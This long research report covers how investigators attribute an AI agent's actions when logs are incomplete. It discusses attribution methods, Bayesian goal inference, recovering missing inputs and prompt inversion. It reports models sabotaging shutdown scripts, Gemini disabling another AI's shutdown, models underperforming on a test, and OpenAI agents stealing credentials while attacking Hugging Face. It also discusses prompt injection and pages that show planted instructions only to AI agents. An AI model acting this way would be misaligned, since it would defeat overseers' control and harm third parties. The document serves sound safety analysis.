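The evidence for the method is limited. Qian and colleagues built eight runs with Llama 3.1 70B and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. The method's top sentence was among those that all five marked 94% of the time, compared with 81% for deleting one sentence at a time. This measures agreement with human readers, who may make the same mistakes as the method. The order of events also affects the scores. If two emails contain the same request, the first may get nearly all the credit because the action is already likely when the second arrives.

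*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set of more than 1,300 runs, including ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals. Each run has one component labelled as the root cause and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of others that carried its influence forward. AI models helped to write the labels and people reviewed them. Chen and colleagues treat a tool call and its output as a single component, which is reasonable when the record is complete. But an investigator whose log contains only the calls would appear to have every component while missing the outputs that the agent read.

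### Attribution that answers an audit question

An action can have several sources. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. A method that returns one main cause would leave out the others.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore add a question to the input, such as which policy governed the action or where a parameter came from. Their method compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail being asked about. For the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The method uses a small open model in place of the agent's own, so an investigator does not need access to the agent's model. It measures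 how strongly each part of the history affects the small model's preference between the two actions, giving extra weight to text related to the question.

Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about policies, parameters, the spread of failures and unsafe behaviour. On a held-out set of 1,041, a combination of three small models found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they tried. Claude was slightly better at recovering the intermediate steps.

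Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rankings depended on the question. They scored each ranking by the position of the correct source, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average score was 0.671 with the right question and 0.355 with an unrelated one. The method therefore responds to the question, but it still ranks the wrong source first more than a third of the time. Liu and colleagues say that it traces evidence in the visible history and does not establish what happened inside the model or who was responsible.

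### What remains when tool outputs are missing

All three methods were built for complete histories. Losing the tool outputs affects each of them differently:

| Method | What it needs | What is left without tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: weaken outside content | The task, past actions, all tool outputs and the agent's model | A cruder test with blank outputs, which can show whether the instructions alone produce the action; the blanks may confuse the agent |
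| Qian and colleagues: reveal the run in order | Every component in order, and the probability the model gives to the action | Credit shifts to the next surviving component, often the agent's own reasoning about the missing text |
| Liu and colleagues: answer a question | The visible history, the action and a question | Questions about the operator's policy may still have answers; for others, the method ranks whatever survives |

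The shift of credit can be useful. If the assistant mentions "the lawyer's request" in its reasoning just before it sends the contract, the investigator knows what kind of message to look for. But a ranking always has a top item, even when the real cause is absent. In the contract case, the user's request for a summary might rank first because it is the only text left.

Searching the surviving input for the outside address can sometimes work better. If the address doesn't appear there, it probably came from a missing tool output or a memory that nobody saved, unless the model invented it. Its absence shows that the surviving record is not enough to explain the email, although it doesn't reveal who supplied the address.

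### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Even a complete record does not settle which explanation is right. In 2025 researchers disagreed about why models sabotaged a shutdown script, although they could see every instruction the models had received.

In the original experiments, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

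A desire to survive would explain this, as would a reckless determination to finish the problems or confusion about which instruction came first. Some early commenters favoured confusion, since a model that allows the shutdown cannot finish its task. In response, Palisade tested four clearer prompts. Resistance fell but did not disappear, and a model called codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Resistance rose in every model tested when the prompt added that the model would never run again, though Palisade thought the models probably recognised this as fiction. OpenAI does not release its models' full chains of thought, so Palisade could not check their reasoning.

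The reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning the team could read. They built a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no advance warning | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
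| The same, with a statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, which may be why it saw no resistance from Gemini after telling the model to allow shutdown.

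A survival drive predicts that a model will resist after the task is finished, and resist more when replacement is imminent, but neither happened here. In the runs where Gemini was warned but did not comply at once, it reasoned about finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The evidence therefore points to both conflicting instructions and a misread situation. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also did not resist in any of 500 runs.

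Ambiguity about priority may not be the whole explanation. Palisade's most emphatic prompt had already told models that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording, which also told the model to keep requesting the next task. The more successful wording clarified both which instruction had priority and how to comply. Google DeepMind concluded that models this sensitive to wording do not have a strong survival drive, but it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A mild preference would also fit Palisade's "never run again" result, since it might affect behavior only where the instructions leave the model some discretion.

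Palisade published its tests of clearer prompts while Google DeepMind was still preparing its post, so Palisade was responding to earlier commenters, not to the post. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* is a later replication in which a participant in a one-week project tried Google DeepMind's style of prompt in Palisade's own environment. The model o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with the clarified one. The true rate with the clarified prompt could still be as high as about 4%, but the drop is too large to be chance.

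Another commenter on Palisade's post suggested that the models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring them. The commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that gave a model points for allowing shutdown, and o3 and o4-mini then never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each. A year later, OpenAI's agents were similarly focused on scoring when they attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer.

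Some of the disagreement was about what counts as self-preservation. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour people have long worried about, because staying on helps with almost any goal. On this view, the clarified prompt shows only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions. Another participant replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. Both sides could accept the same experimental results. The distinction matters to an investigator because a goal from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes, while a goal of the model's own should appear in unrelated tasks.

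Later work has mostly supported the narrower reading of Palisade's results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but says most of Palisade's results for twelve other models may be evidence against widespread resistance.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, found the same pattern in a different test. Models read a document saying that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent their deployment and lead to further training to remove knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in 60.5% of runs, which looked like an attempt to protect itself, but its reasoning showed that it often thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers edited the document to clarify what the user wanted, R1's figure fell to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. The edits also made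 the document longer and the threat less prominent, so the models may have paid less attention to the threat. The evidence that the models scored low to satisfy the user is stronger for R1, whose reasoning was available, than for o3.

Other experiments are harder to explain by instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said their prompts contained no such language, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a history of friendly interactions. Including that history may itself have encouraged the behavior. Gerson and Aditya recommend checking whether a test supplies both a harmful action and a reason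 for taking it, because the model may then be responding to the suggestion.

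## Estimating the goal when the observations are unknown

An investigator who has listed the rival explanations, but cannot see what the agent read, can still estimate how probable each goal is. For each goal, the investigator considers every message the agent might have read, works out how likely the logged actions would have been after each one, and averages these likelihoods, weighted by how probable each message was. A goal becomes more probable if it makes the actions likely across many plausible messages, and less probable if it makes them likely only after a rare one.

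### Averaging over the possible observations

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to how probable the goal was beforehand, times how probable the actions are for an agent with that goal. The second quantity depends on observations that the log doesn't contain, so the investigator adds it up over all the possibilities:

P(G | A) ∝ P(G) × Σₒ P(O | G) × P(A | O, G)

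- G is a goal the agent might have, and A is the set of actions in the log.
- O is one possible version of everything the agent read that the log leaves out, including hidden instructions from the operator.
- P(G), the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone looks at the actions.
- P(O | G) is the chance that an agent with goal G would have read O.
- P(A | O, G) is the chance that it would then have acted as the log shows.
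- Σₒ means adding up the results for every possible O, and ∝ means that the totals for the different goals still need scaling so that they add up to 1.
- P(G | A), the posterior, is the answer: the probability of the goal once the actions have been taken into account.

For a run with many steps, the two terms after the Σ break down into one pair of factors per step. If Hₜ is the agent's context before step t, as in AttriGuard, then

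P(O | G) × P(A | O, G) = Πₜ π(Aₜ | Hₜ, G) × P(Oₜ | Hₜ, Aₜ)

The first factor is the chance that an agent with goal G picks its logged action in that context. The second is the chance that the action returns observation Oₜ. Πₜ multiplies the results for all steps.

In the contract case, suppose that one message is missing and that the assistant could have either of two goals. An obedient assistant acts on requests it finds in the inbox, whoever wrote them. A harmful one wants outsiders to have the company's contracts, although nobody gave it that aim. The example uses invented numbers. One assistant in a hundred is harmful, and 3% of messages contain an instruction to send the file. An obedient assistant sends the contract 50% of the time after such an instruction and 0.1% of the time without one, by mistake. A harmful assistant sends it 60% of the time either way. In 100,000 runs, that gives:

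| Assistant's goal | Message contains an instruction? | Runs | Runs in which it sends the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Yes | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| Obedient | No | 96,030 | 96 |
| Harmful | Yes | 30 | 18 |
| Harmful | No | 970 | 582 |

The assistant sends the contract in 2,181 runs and is harmful in 600 of them. Sending the contract is therefore strong evidence of a harmful goal, raising its probability from 1% to about 28%, but the assistant is still more likely to be obedient.

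If the investigator recovers the message and it is innocuous, only the two "No" rows remain, and the probability of a harmful goal rises to 86%. If the message contains an instruction, the probability falls to 1.2%. From the table, the chance that the missing message contained an instruction is 1,503 out of 2,181, or 69%. Finding an instruction would largely clear the assistant of having a harmful goal of its own, but it would not show whether the lawyer or a thief wrote the instruction.

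### How far the answer rests on assumed rates

The 28% depends heavily on the assumption that 3% of messages contain an instruction. That share might be 0.3% if a mail filter removed most planted text, or 30% during a wave of attacks on the company.

| Share of messages with an instruction | Probability of a harmful goal, message unseen |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 71% |
| 3% | 28% |
| 30% | 4% |

The assistant's behavior and the log are the same in all three rows. Two investigators could agree on every fact about the assistant and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what its inbox was like.

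The estimate also depends on the prior. If one assistant in a thousand is harmful instead of one in a hundred, the probability that this one is harmful falls from 28% to about 4%. Reporting separately how much the action changes the odds lets readers apply their own prior. At the 3% rate, a harmful assistant is about 38 times as likely as an obedient one to send the contract. At 0.3% it is about 240 times as likely, and at 30% only four times.

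### When the missing record is itself evidence

The missing message may itself be evidence, if records disappear more often under one goal than under the other. The calculation so far ignores this. To include it, the investigator multiplies each goal's total by the chance that the record would go missing under that goal. Suppose records go missing five times as often when the assistant is harmful, perhaps because it deletes them. Each of the 600 harmful runs then counts five times as much as each of the 1,581 obedient ones, and the probability that the assistant is harmful rises from 28% to about 65%. If records go missing at random, the factor is the same for both goals and the probability stays at 28%.

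Messages go missing "at random" only if their absence is unrelated to both their contents and the assistant's goal. A thief's message, for example, might tell the assistant to delete it after sending the file. If messages with an instruction go missing five times as often as other messages, whatever the assistant's goal, the probability of a harmful goal falls to about 8%. A deleted message can therefore more than double that probability or remove most of it, depending on who had a reason to delete the message.

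Before treating a loss as suspicious, an investigator should find out who could delete the record and how often comparable records disappear. If the mail system erases everything after 30 days, the loss is not evidence about the agent's goal. In the Hugging Face case, METR found weak signs that agents had caused some of the resets that erased records of their own activity. If they did, those losses are related to the agents' behaviour, but causing a reset while trying to escape a container is different from deliberately destroying evidence.

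### What researchers have recovered from partial views

Most research on this problem is about people, animals and robots moving around small maps, rather than agents that read email. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the general approach in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. A planner turns a goal into actions, and inverse planning works backwards from the actions to find which goal would have led a roughly rational agent to take them.

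Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), treat the case closest to an action log, in which the observer sees none of the agent's observations and may miss some of its actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent's belief is a set of probabilities about that state, which it updates with each observation.

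In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is most likely in drawer 2 and has only a 0.1 chance of being in drawer 1. When an item is in the drawer he opens, he overlooks it 20% of the time. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The probability that he wants only A rises from 0.40 to 0.53, because he probably missed it in drawer 1, failed to find it in drawer 2 and went back to check.

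The method estimates these figures by simulation instead of summing over every possible O. For each goal, a planner computes the expected cost of every action from every belief. The program then simulates thousands of runs in which the agent usually picks the action that has the lowest expected cost and receives observations drawn at random. The estimate of P(A | G) is the share of runs that contain the logged actions in the logged order.

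Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on simulated agents, giving it a random 30%, 50% or 70% of their actions. When the agent was cooking one of five dishes in a kitchen, the method picked the right dish in 73%, 85% and 95% of cases, respectively. In an office task with three possible goals, it was right every time, even with 30% of the actions. These results are encouraging, but the same planner produced both the agents' behaviour and the predictions, so the observer's model of the agents was exactly right.

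Ramírez and Geffner also show how a missing action can be informative. If the log always records a certain kind of action, the observer can reject any simulated run that contains more of those actions than the log does. A mail server that records every outgoing email would show whether the assistant had sent anything else to the outside address, even if the assistant's own log had gaps.

*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) uses a similar sum for a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person, though other workers sometimes block its view. The method assumes the observer knows where the gaps are. That is reasonable for a blocked camera, but some of the OpenAI transcripts ended early with nothing to mark the missing part.

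*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared a model of this kind with human judgement. In one scene, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought a Mexican truck might be round the corner, although none appears in the scene.

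The first experiment used 73 such scenes. Participants saw the whole map, so they knew what came into the student's view at each step, and they rated his desires and his initial beliefs. The model's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler model, which assumed the student knew from the start where every truck was, failed completely on beliefs. It also did worse on desires, at 0.72, so assuming that an agent knows more than it does can distort estimates of its desires too.

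The second experiment hid the food carts from the participants but told them which food the agent preferred. They had to work out from the agent's path which cart stood where. The model's answers again correlated with theirs at 0.91. The equivalent in the contract case is to assume that the assistant is obedient and infer what it read. The probability that the message contained an instruction is then 94% (1,485 out of 1,581).

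Participants could therefore infer either the agent's desires or what it saw when they knew the other, but an investigator who has only an action log knows neither. The correlations also measure how closely the model's inferences match people's, and both may be wrong. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger model judgements about behaviour that nobody saw, such as concluding from a chewed pencil that its owner was anxious. The supplier in the contract case is in a similar position because it sees only that its prices have leaked.

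Inverse rational control, a related method from neuroscience, assumes that an animal acts rationally on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and estimates both those beliefs and the animal's rewards. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) gave their observer the agent's sensory observations as well as its actions. Their simulated agent foraged from two boxes whose colours were unreliable cues to whether they held food, and it had wrong beliefs about how often food appeared. The method recovered those beliefs and the penalties the agent assigned to moving and opening boxes.

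*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for estimating an agent's rewards and assumptions without seeing its observations. The observer knows the true state of the world and the agent's actions, but not the noisy signals the agent received. The simulated agent has to reach a firefly that blinks once and disappears, while judging its own movement from the ground passing beneath it. The method draws 50 possible sets of observations and computes what the agent would have believed after each. It then adjusts its estimates of the agent's rewards and assumptions to make the real actions as likely as possible. With data from 500 attempts, the estimates came close to the true values.

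In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) used a shortcut, filling in only the most probable observation at each step. This is reasonable when observations are slightly noisy readings of a known scene, but it would give a badly wrong answer in the contract case. There, 97% of messages contain no instruction, so an investigator using the shortcut would assume the message had none and report 86% instead of 28%.

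In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) study agents that may have false beliefs, biases or both. Their observer sees a map and the agent's path across it, but not what the agent knows. In one example, somebody takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. They may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, they may have wanted the café all along and gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, or they may choose somewhat randomly. The method gives each explanation a probability. When 40 people wrote their own explanations, they and the model agreed on which three of four types of explanation were most plausible.

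An agent does not always prefer the option it chooses most often. In another test, the agent went to the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. The model still gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts, and 54% of 50 people also thought the agent preferred it.

The methods differ in what the observer sees and in what it has to know beforehand:

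| Work | Does the observer see what the agent observed? | What the observer must already know | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner | No, and it misses some actions | The possible goals, the agent's starting beliefs and how its world works | The goal |
| Baker and colleagues, first experiment | In effect, because the map shows what was in view | The layout and the cost of moving | Desires and starting beliefs |
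| Baker and colleagues, second experiment | No | The agent's preferences | Where the carts were, and so what the agent saw |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | The structure of the task | Rewards and mistaken assumptions |
| Kwon and colleagues | No, but it sees the true state of the world | The structure of the task | Rewards and mistaken assumptions |
| Evans and colleagues | It sees the map, but not what the agent knew of it | The kinds of bias the agent might have | Preferences, false beliefs and biases, often with several explanations left |

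### Why an action can fit any goal

Each of these methods restricts what the agent could have seen or believed. Without any restriction, some possible message would make almost any action reasonable for almost any goal. For example, an obedient assistant might delete a company's backups after reading that they were infected. In the contract case, an investigator who knows nothing about the inbox must allow the share of messages with an instruction to be anything from 0% to 100%. The probability of a harmful goal can then be anywhere from 86% down to 1.2%, the same two figures as when the investigator recovers the message, and only information about the inputs can narrow that range.

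Even a complete observation record would leave the agent's goal ambiguous. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, note that more than one set of rewards can explain the same behaviour, a familiar difficulty in estimating rewards from actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is much worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

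Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair, (p, R). R is the reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and p is the planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation, and looks for pairs such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every R belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce π.

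Choosing the simplest pair of planner and rewards does not reliably identify an agent's goal. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One is an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses, and another is an agent whose only desire, at every moment, is to do exactly what it does. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also gives a pair about as simple as the original. An assistant that competently tries to leak contracts would thus behave the same way as one that wants to protect them but always picks the worst option for doing so, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

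These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the description people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, but present this as a conjecture.

How much this matters to an investigation depends on what the investigator wants to know. Once the policy is fully known, all the rival pairs predict the same behaviour, so little is lost if a claim about intent is only a prediction of what the agent would do when conditions change. But the pairs differ on whether the agent meant to cause harm or did so by mistake, and a judgement of purpose or negligence depends on that difference.

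### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One approach is to look at repeated behaviour. If the assistant sends contracts outside the company on two mornings, after two unrelated messages that are both missing, the probability of a harmful goal rises from 28% to 93%. But if the second message was a copy of the first, the probability rises only to 33%, because a single instruction would explain both emails. Repetition is strong evidence only when the unseen inputs vary independently. Inaction is also evidence. If the assistant had an equally good opportunity the next day and sent nothing, the probability would fall from 28% to about 13%.

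Repeated behaviour helps when the agent's observations are unknown, but it does not help determine how rational the agent is. It therefore does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

A second reply is to restrict the inputs. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an agent's rewards and its beliefs about the world together is generally ill-posed (the data do not fix one answer), but say that a sufficiently constrained model can solve the problem. An investigator can get constraints from surviving records. Suppose 300 other messages from the same inbox survive and none contains an instruction to send a file. The true rate of such instructions is then probably below about 1% (the usual 95% limit). This raises the lower limit on the probability of a harmful goal to about 50%, from 1.2%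 for somebody who knows nothing about the inbox. The estimate works only if the missing message came from the same mixture as the others, which may not be true if an attacker aimed it at this user.

The third reply starts from the fact that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone. An investigator also needs such assumptions, for example that an assistant trying to protect contracts would not reliably do the opposite. It is better to state these assumptions so that critics can dispute them.

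A decision-maker's uncertainty can sometimes make their preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people making yes-or-no decisions on incomplete information, and how many decisions an observer needs to see to learn which kind of mistake a person would rather make. The observer needs fewer when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, a cautious assistant and a careless one would act alike if every request were obviously genuine or obviously forged, but they would act differently on borderline requests. But an investigator who doesn't know whether a request was borderline learns much less from the assistant's decision.

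### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

In the food-truck experiments, the agent's desires stay the same throughout an episode and only its beliefs change. But text that a language model reads can change its goals, and prompt injection depends on this. The contract example avoids this problem by treating obedience as the lasting goal and sending the file as a task supplied by the message. An investigator who instead defined the goal as "send the contract" would find it in both the hijacked assistant and the harmful one, and could not use the calculation to tell them apart.

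Ramírez and Geffner assume that the observer and the agent share the same model of the world, and leave the case where their models differ for future work. The models differed in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents' motive rested on a false belief about the scorer. A calculation that used the real scorer would have all but ruled out that motive.

There are also far too many possible inputs to list. The second food-truck experiment had only 24 possible worlds, counting where the carts stood and which were open, while an email can contain any text. An investigator could have another language model write plausible emails and average over those. But rare messages matter most, and a small sample will often miss them. If 0.3% of messages contain an instruction, a sample of 100 will contain none about 74% of the time. The investigator would then report 86% instead of 71%. Attackers also choose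 wording that works on a particular assistant, so ordinary email is a poor guide to what they would send.

Most of these methods assume that agents are more likely to choose an action the better it looks to them. But language models can behave very differently after a change in wording that hardly affects the stakes. In the shutdown experiments, for example, clearer instructions stopped o4-mini from resisting, although the task was the same. A planning model based on rewards and penalties would not predict this change.

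The model of Baker and colleagues also assumes an agent that doesn't think about who is watching. The student looking for lunch isn't trying to mislead anybody about his taste in food, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the scorer. A harmful assistant that expected someone to check its emails might behave well on most mornings, and its good behaviour would then be weaker evidence than the 13% above suggests.

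One advantage of studying a language model rather than a person or animal is that an investigator who can still run the model can measure some of these numbers instead of assuming them. The investigator could give the assistant thousands of emails with and without an instruction, count how often it sends the file in each case, and use those rates in place of the invented 50% and 0.1%. The other two figures are harder to measure because nobody has a verified collection of harmful assistants from which to count how common they are or how often they would send the contract.

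## Recovering missing observations from other sources

When nobody stored what an agent read, other records may contain a copy of the text, or at least show that the agent received something. The table ranks six common substitutes from most to least reliable.

| Substitute | What it can supply | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Log kept by the server the agent contacted | The time and address of each request, sometimes the reply | Many servers log the size of a reply but not its text; an attacker who runs the server can edit the log |
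| Network record from the agent's side | When the agent connected, to which site, and how much data came back | Encryption usually hides the text |
| Cached copy | The full text of a page | It may date from another day, and the site made it for another visitor |
| The agent's own later quotation | The passage the agent says it acted on | The agent may shorten, garble or invent it, and omits whatever it didn't think worth quoting |
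| Running the tool again | The usual form of the output | Files, inboxes and search results change, and a repeated call may send a second email |
| Fetching the page again | The page as it is now | Its owner may have edited it since, or may show the investigator a different version |

The first two rank highest because they were recorded at the time of the action and the agent usually can't alter them. But they rarely contain the text the agent read, so an investigator often has to combine them with a lower-ranked source. For example, if the server logged a reply of 48,000 bytes and the cached page has 46,000, the agent probably read a different version from the cached one.

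In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of instruction files to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that periodically wakes them to fetch and follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. The researchers found 41 copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and identified six changes over about five weeks. After an 8 February rule limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Someone who saw only the posts might have attributed this drop to the newer agents being less sociable.

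An archived copy can also mislead investigators. Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, but the first archived copy of the new version dates from 5 March. An investigator studying an agent's behaviour on 3 March would find the old checklist and could easily assume that the agent had read it.

Fetching a page again is riskier still, because a site can show different content to different visitors. It can distinguish them by the name their browser reports, their network address, or how quickly they move between pages. Some sites do this for ordinary reasons, such as serving a plain version to automated readers, but an attacker can use the same method to show a planted instruction only to AI agents. The investigator should therefore fetch the page twice, once with the agent's own software and once with an ordinary browser. A difference between the copies may indicate targeting, but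 two clean copies do not rule it out, since the attacker may have removed the instruction by then.

A clean copy can therefore be very weak evidence. Suppose the missing text in the contract case was on a web page, with the same invented rates as before. A record of the page as the agent saw it, with no instruction in it, would raise the probability of a harmful goal from 28% to 86%. A clean copy fetched later would raise it to only 32% if 80% of such instructions disappear before anyone checks, or to 77% if 5% disappear.

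### Inferring a hidden prompt from a model's outputs

Even if no copy of the input survives, the model's output carries some information about it. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities depend on the preceding text. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) defined the task of recovering the prompt from these probabilities, and trained a second model to do it from the probabilities at a single step.

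Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used up to 64 steps, because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later on. This would normally require an enormous amount of data, but the probabilities contain a lot of redundancy. A model computes them from an internal state h, a list of D numbers:

p = softmax(Wh)

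W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Since every probability comes from the same D numbers, D + 1 probabilities are enough to recover the information in h. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

Later methods differ in the access they need. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one written reply from the model. It trains a new model on text that the target model generated, with the order of the tokens reversed, so that it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. Given a reply, the new model writes a prompt that could have led to it. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) searches for an input that reproduces the model's raw output scores, which requires a copy of the model. *Recovering Input Text from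 Hidden States* (2026) starts from the model's internal states and has the highest success rate. But an investigator would have those states only if someone had saved them during the run, and saving the input text would have been easier.

| Work | What the investigator needs | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion* | Token probabilities from one step | 17% for Llama 2 Chat, or 23% with a version tuned to that model |
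| Nazir and colleagues | Token probabilities from many steps | 51% on the same test; 60% for requests to write code |
| Skapars and colleagues | The model and its raw output scores | Natural text of up to 17 tokens, at four times the best earlier rate |
| Suhail and colleagues | One written reply, and enough access to the model to generate training text Described as near-exact, with better scores than earlier methods on token-based measures |
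| *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* | The model and its saved internal states | 97.5% of 200 texts at the most thorough setting |

These rates come from different models and prompts, so they do not show which method is best. They also fall under less favourable conditions. Nazir and colleagues' method recovered only 13% of prompts from conversations unlike its training data, and 5% when the target was the newer Llama 3 Instruct. It did much worse on system prompts, which investigators often want most, scoring 34 to 38 on a word-overlap measure where 100 is perfect, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is because developers train models not to reveal their system prompts.

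System prompts have one advantage, as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out: an outsider can keep querying a service and collect many outputs that depend on the same system prompt, but may have only one output from a hidden user prompt. A lost email is like the user prompt because the assistant read it once and acted on it once. That action may be a single tool call, while the text that led to it may run to thousands of words from a dozen sources.

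Even a perfect method could not always identify the true input. Suhail and colleagues define the answer as any member of a set:

𝒳ᵧ = {x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε}

Here y is the reply, P(· | x) is the range of replies the model might give to prompt x, S measures how far those replies are from y, and ε is the difference the investigator will tolerate. In the contract case, the lawyer's request and the planted line could produce the same email, so both would belong to the set. An investigator can use inversion to get an idea of what kind of message to look for, but not to determine which one arrived.

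### What Hugging Face could tell from its own servers

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to work from its own logs. It used AI analysts to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its role. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face machine run its code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

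From these actions, Hugging Face correctly inferred that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, apparently using software built for security research. It did not know which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial model that somebody had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an openly available model without restrictions. Both suggestions fitted the logs but were wrong, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, mostly on its unreleased research model.

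Hugging Face's disclosure gives no motive. It describes an "adversary" running a "campaign". The company reported the matter to law enforcement, which was sensible because a criminal's agents could have left the same log. It also separated real damage from "decoy activity", which is already a judgement about intent. Some of the apparent decoys may have been agents in separate test runs repeating one another's techniques or failing at their own.

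OpenAI's technical report supplied much of the missing context. The agents ran with some safeguards switched off for the test. They went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material relevant to their tasks, although METR later found that most were mainly interested in the scorer. On 10 July one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board. Hugging Face's servers could record that separate agents used the same credentials, but not how the agents came to share them.

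Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had identified the source of the attack from its own records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had used, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Credentials, file names and network addresses that appear in two sets of records can connect them, even when neither set is enough to explain what happened.

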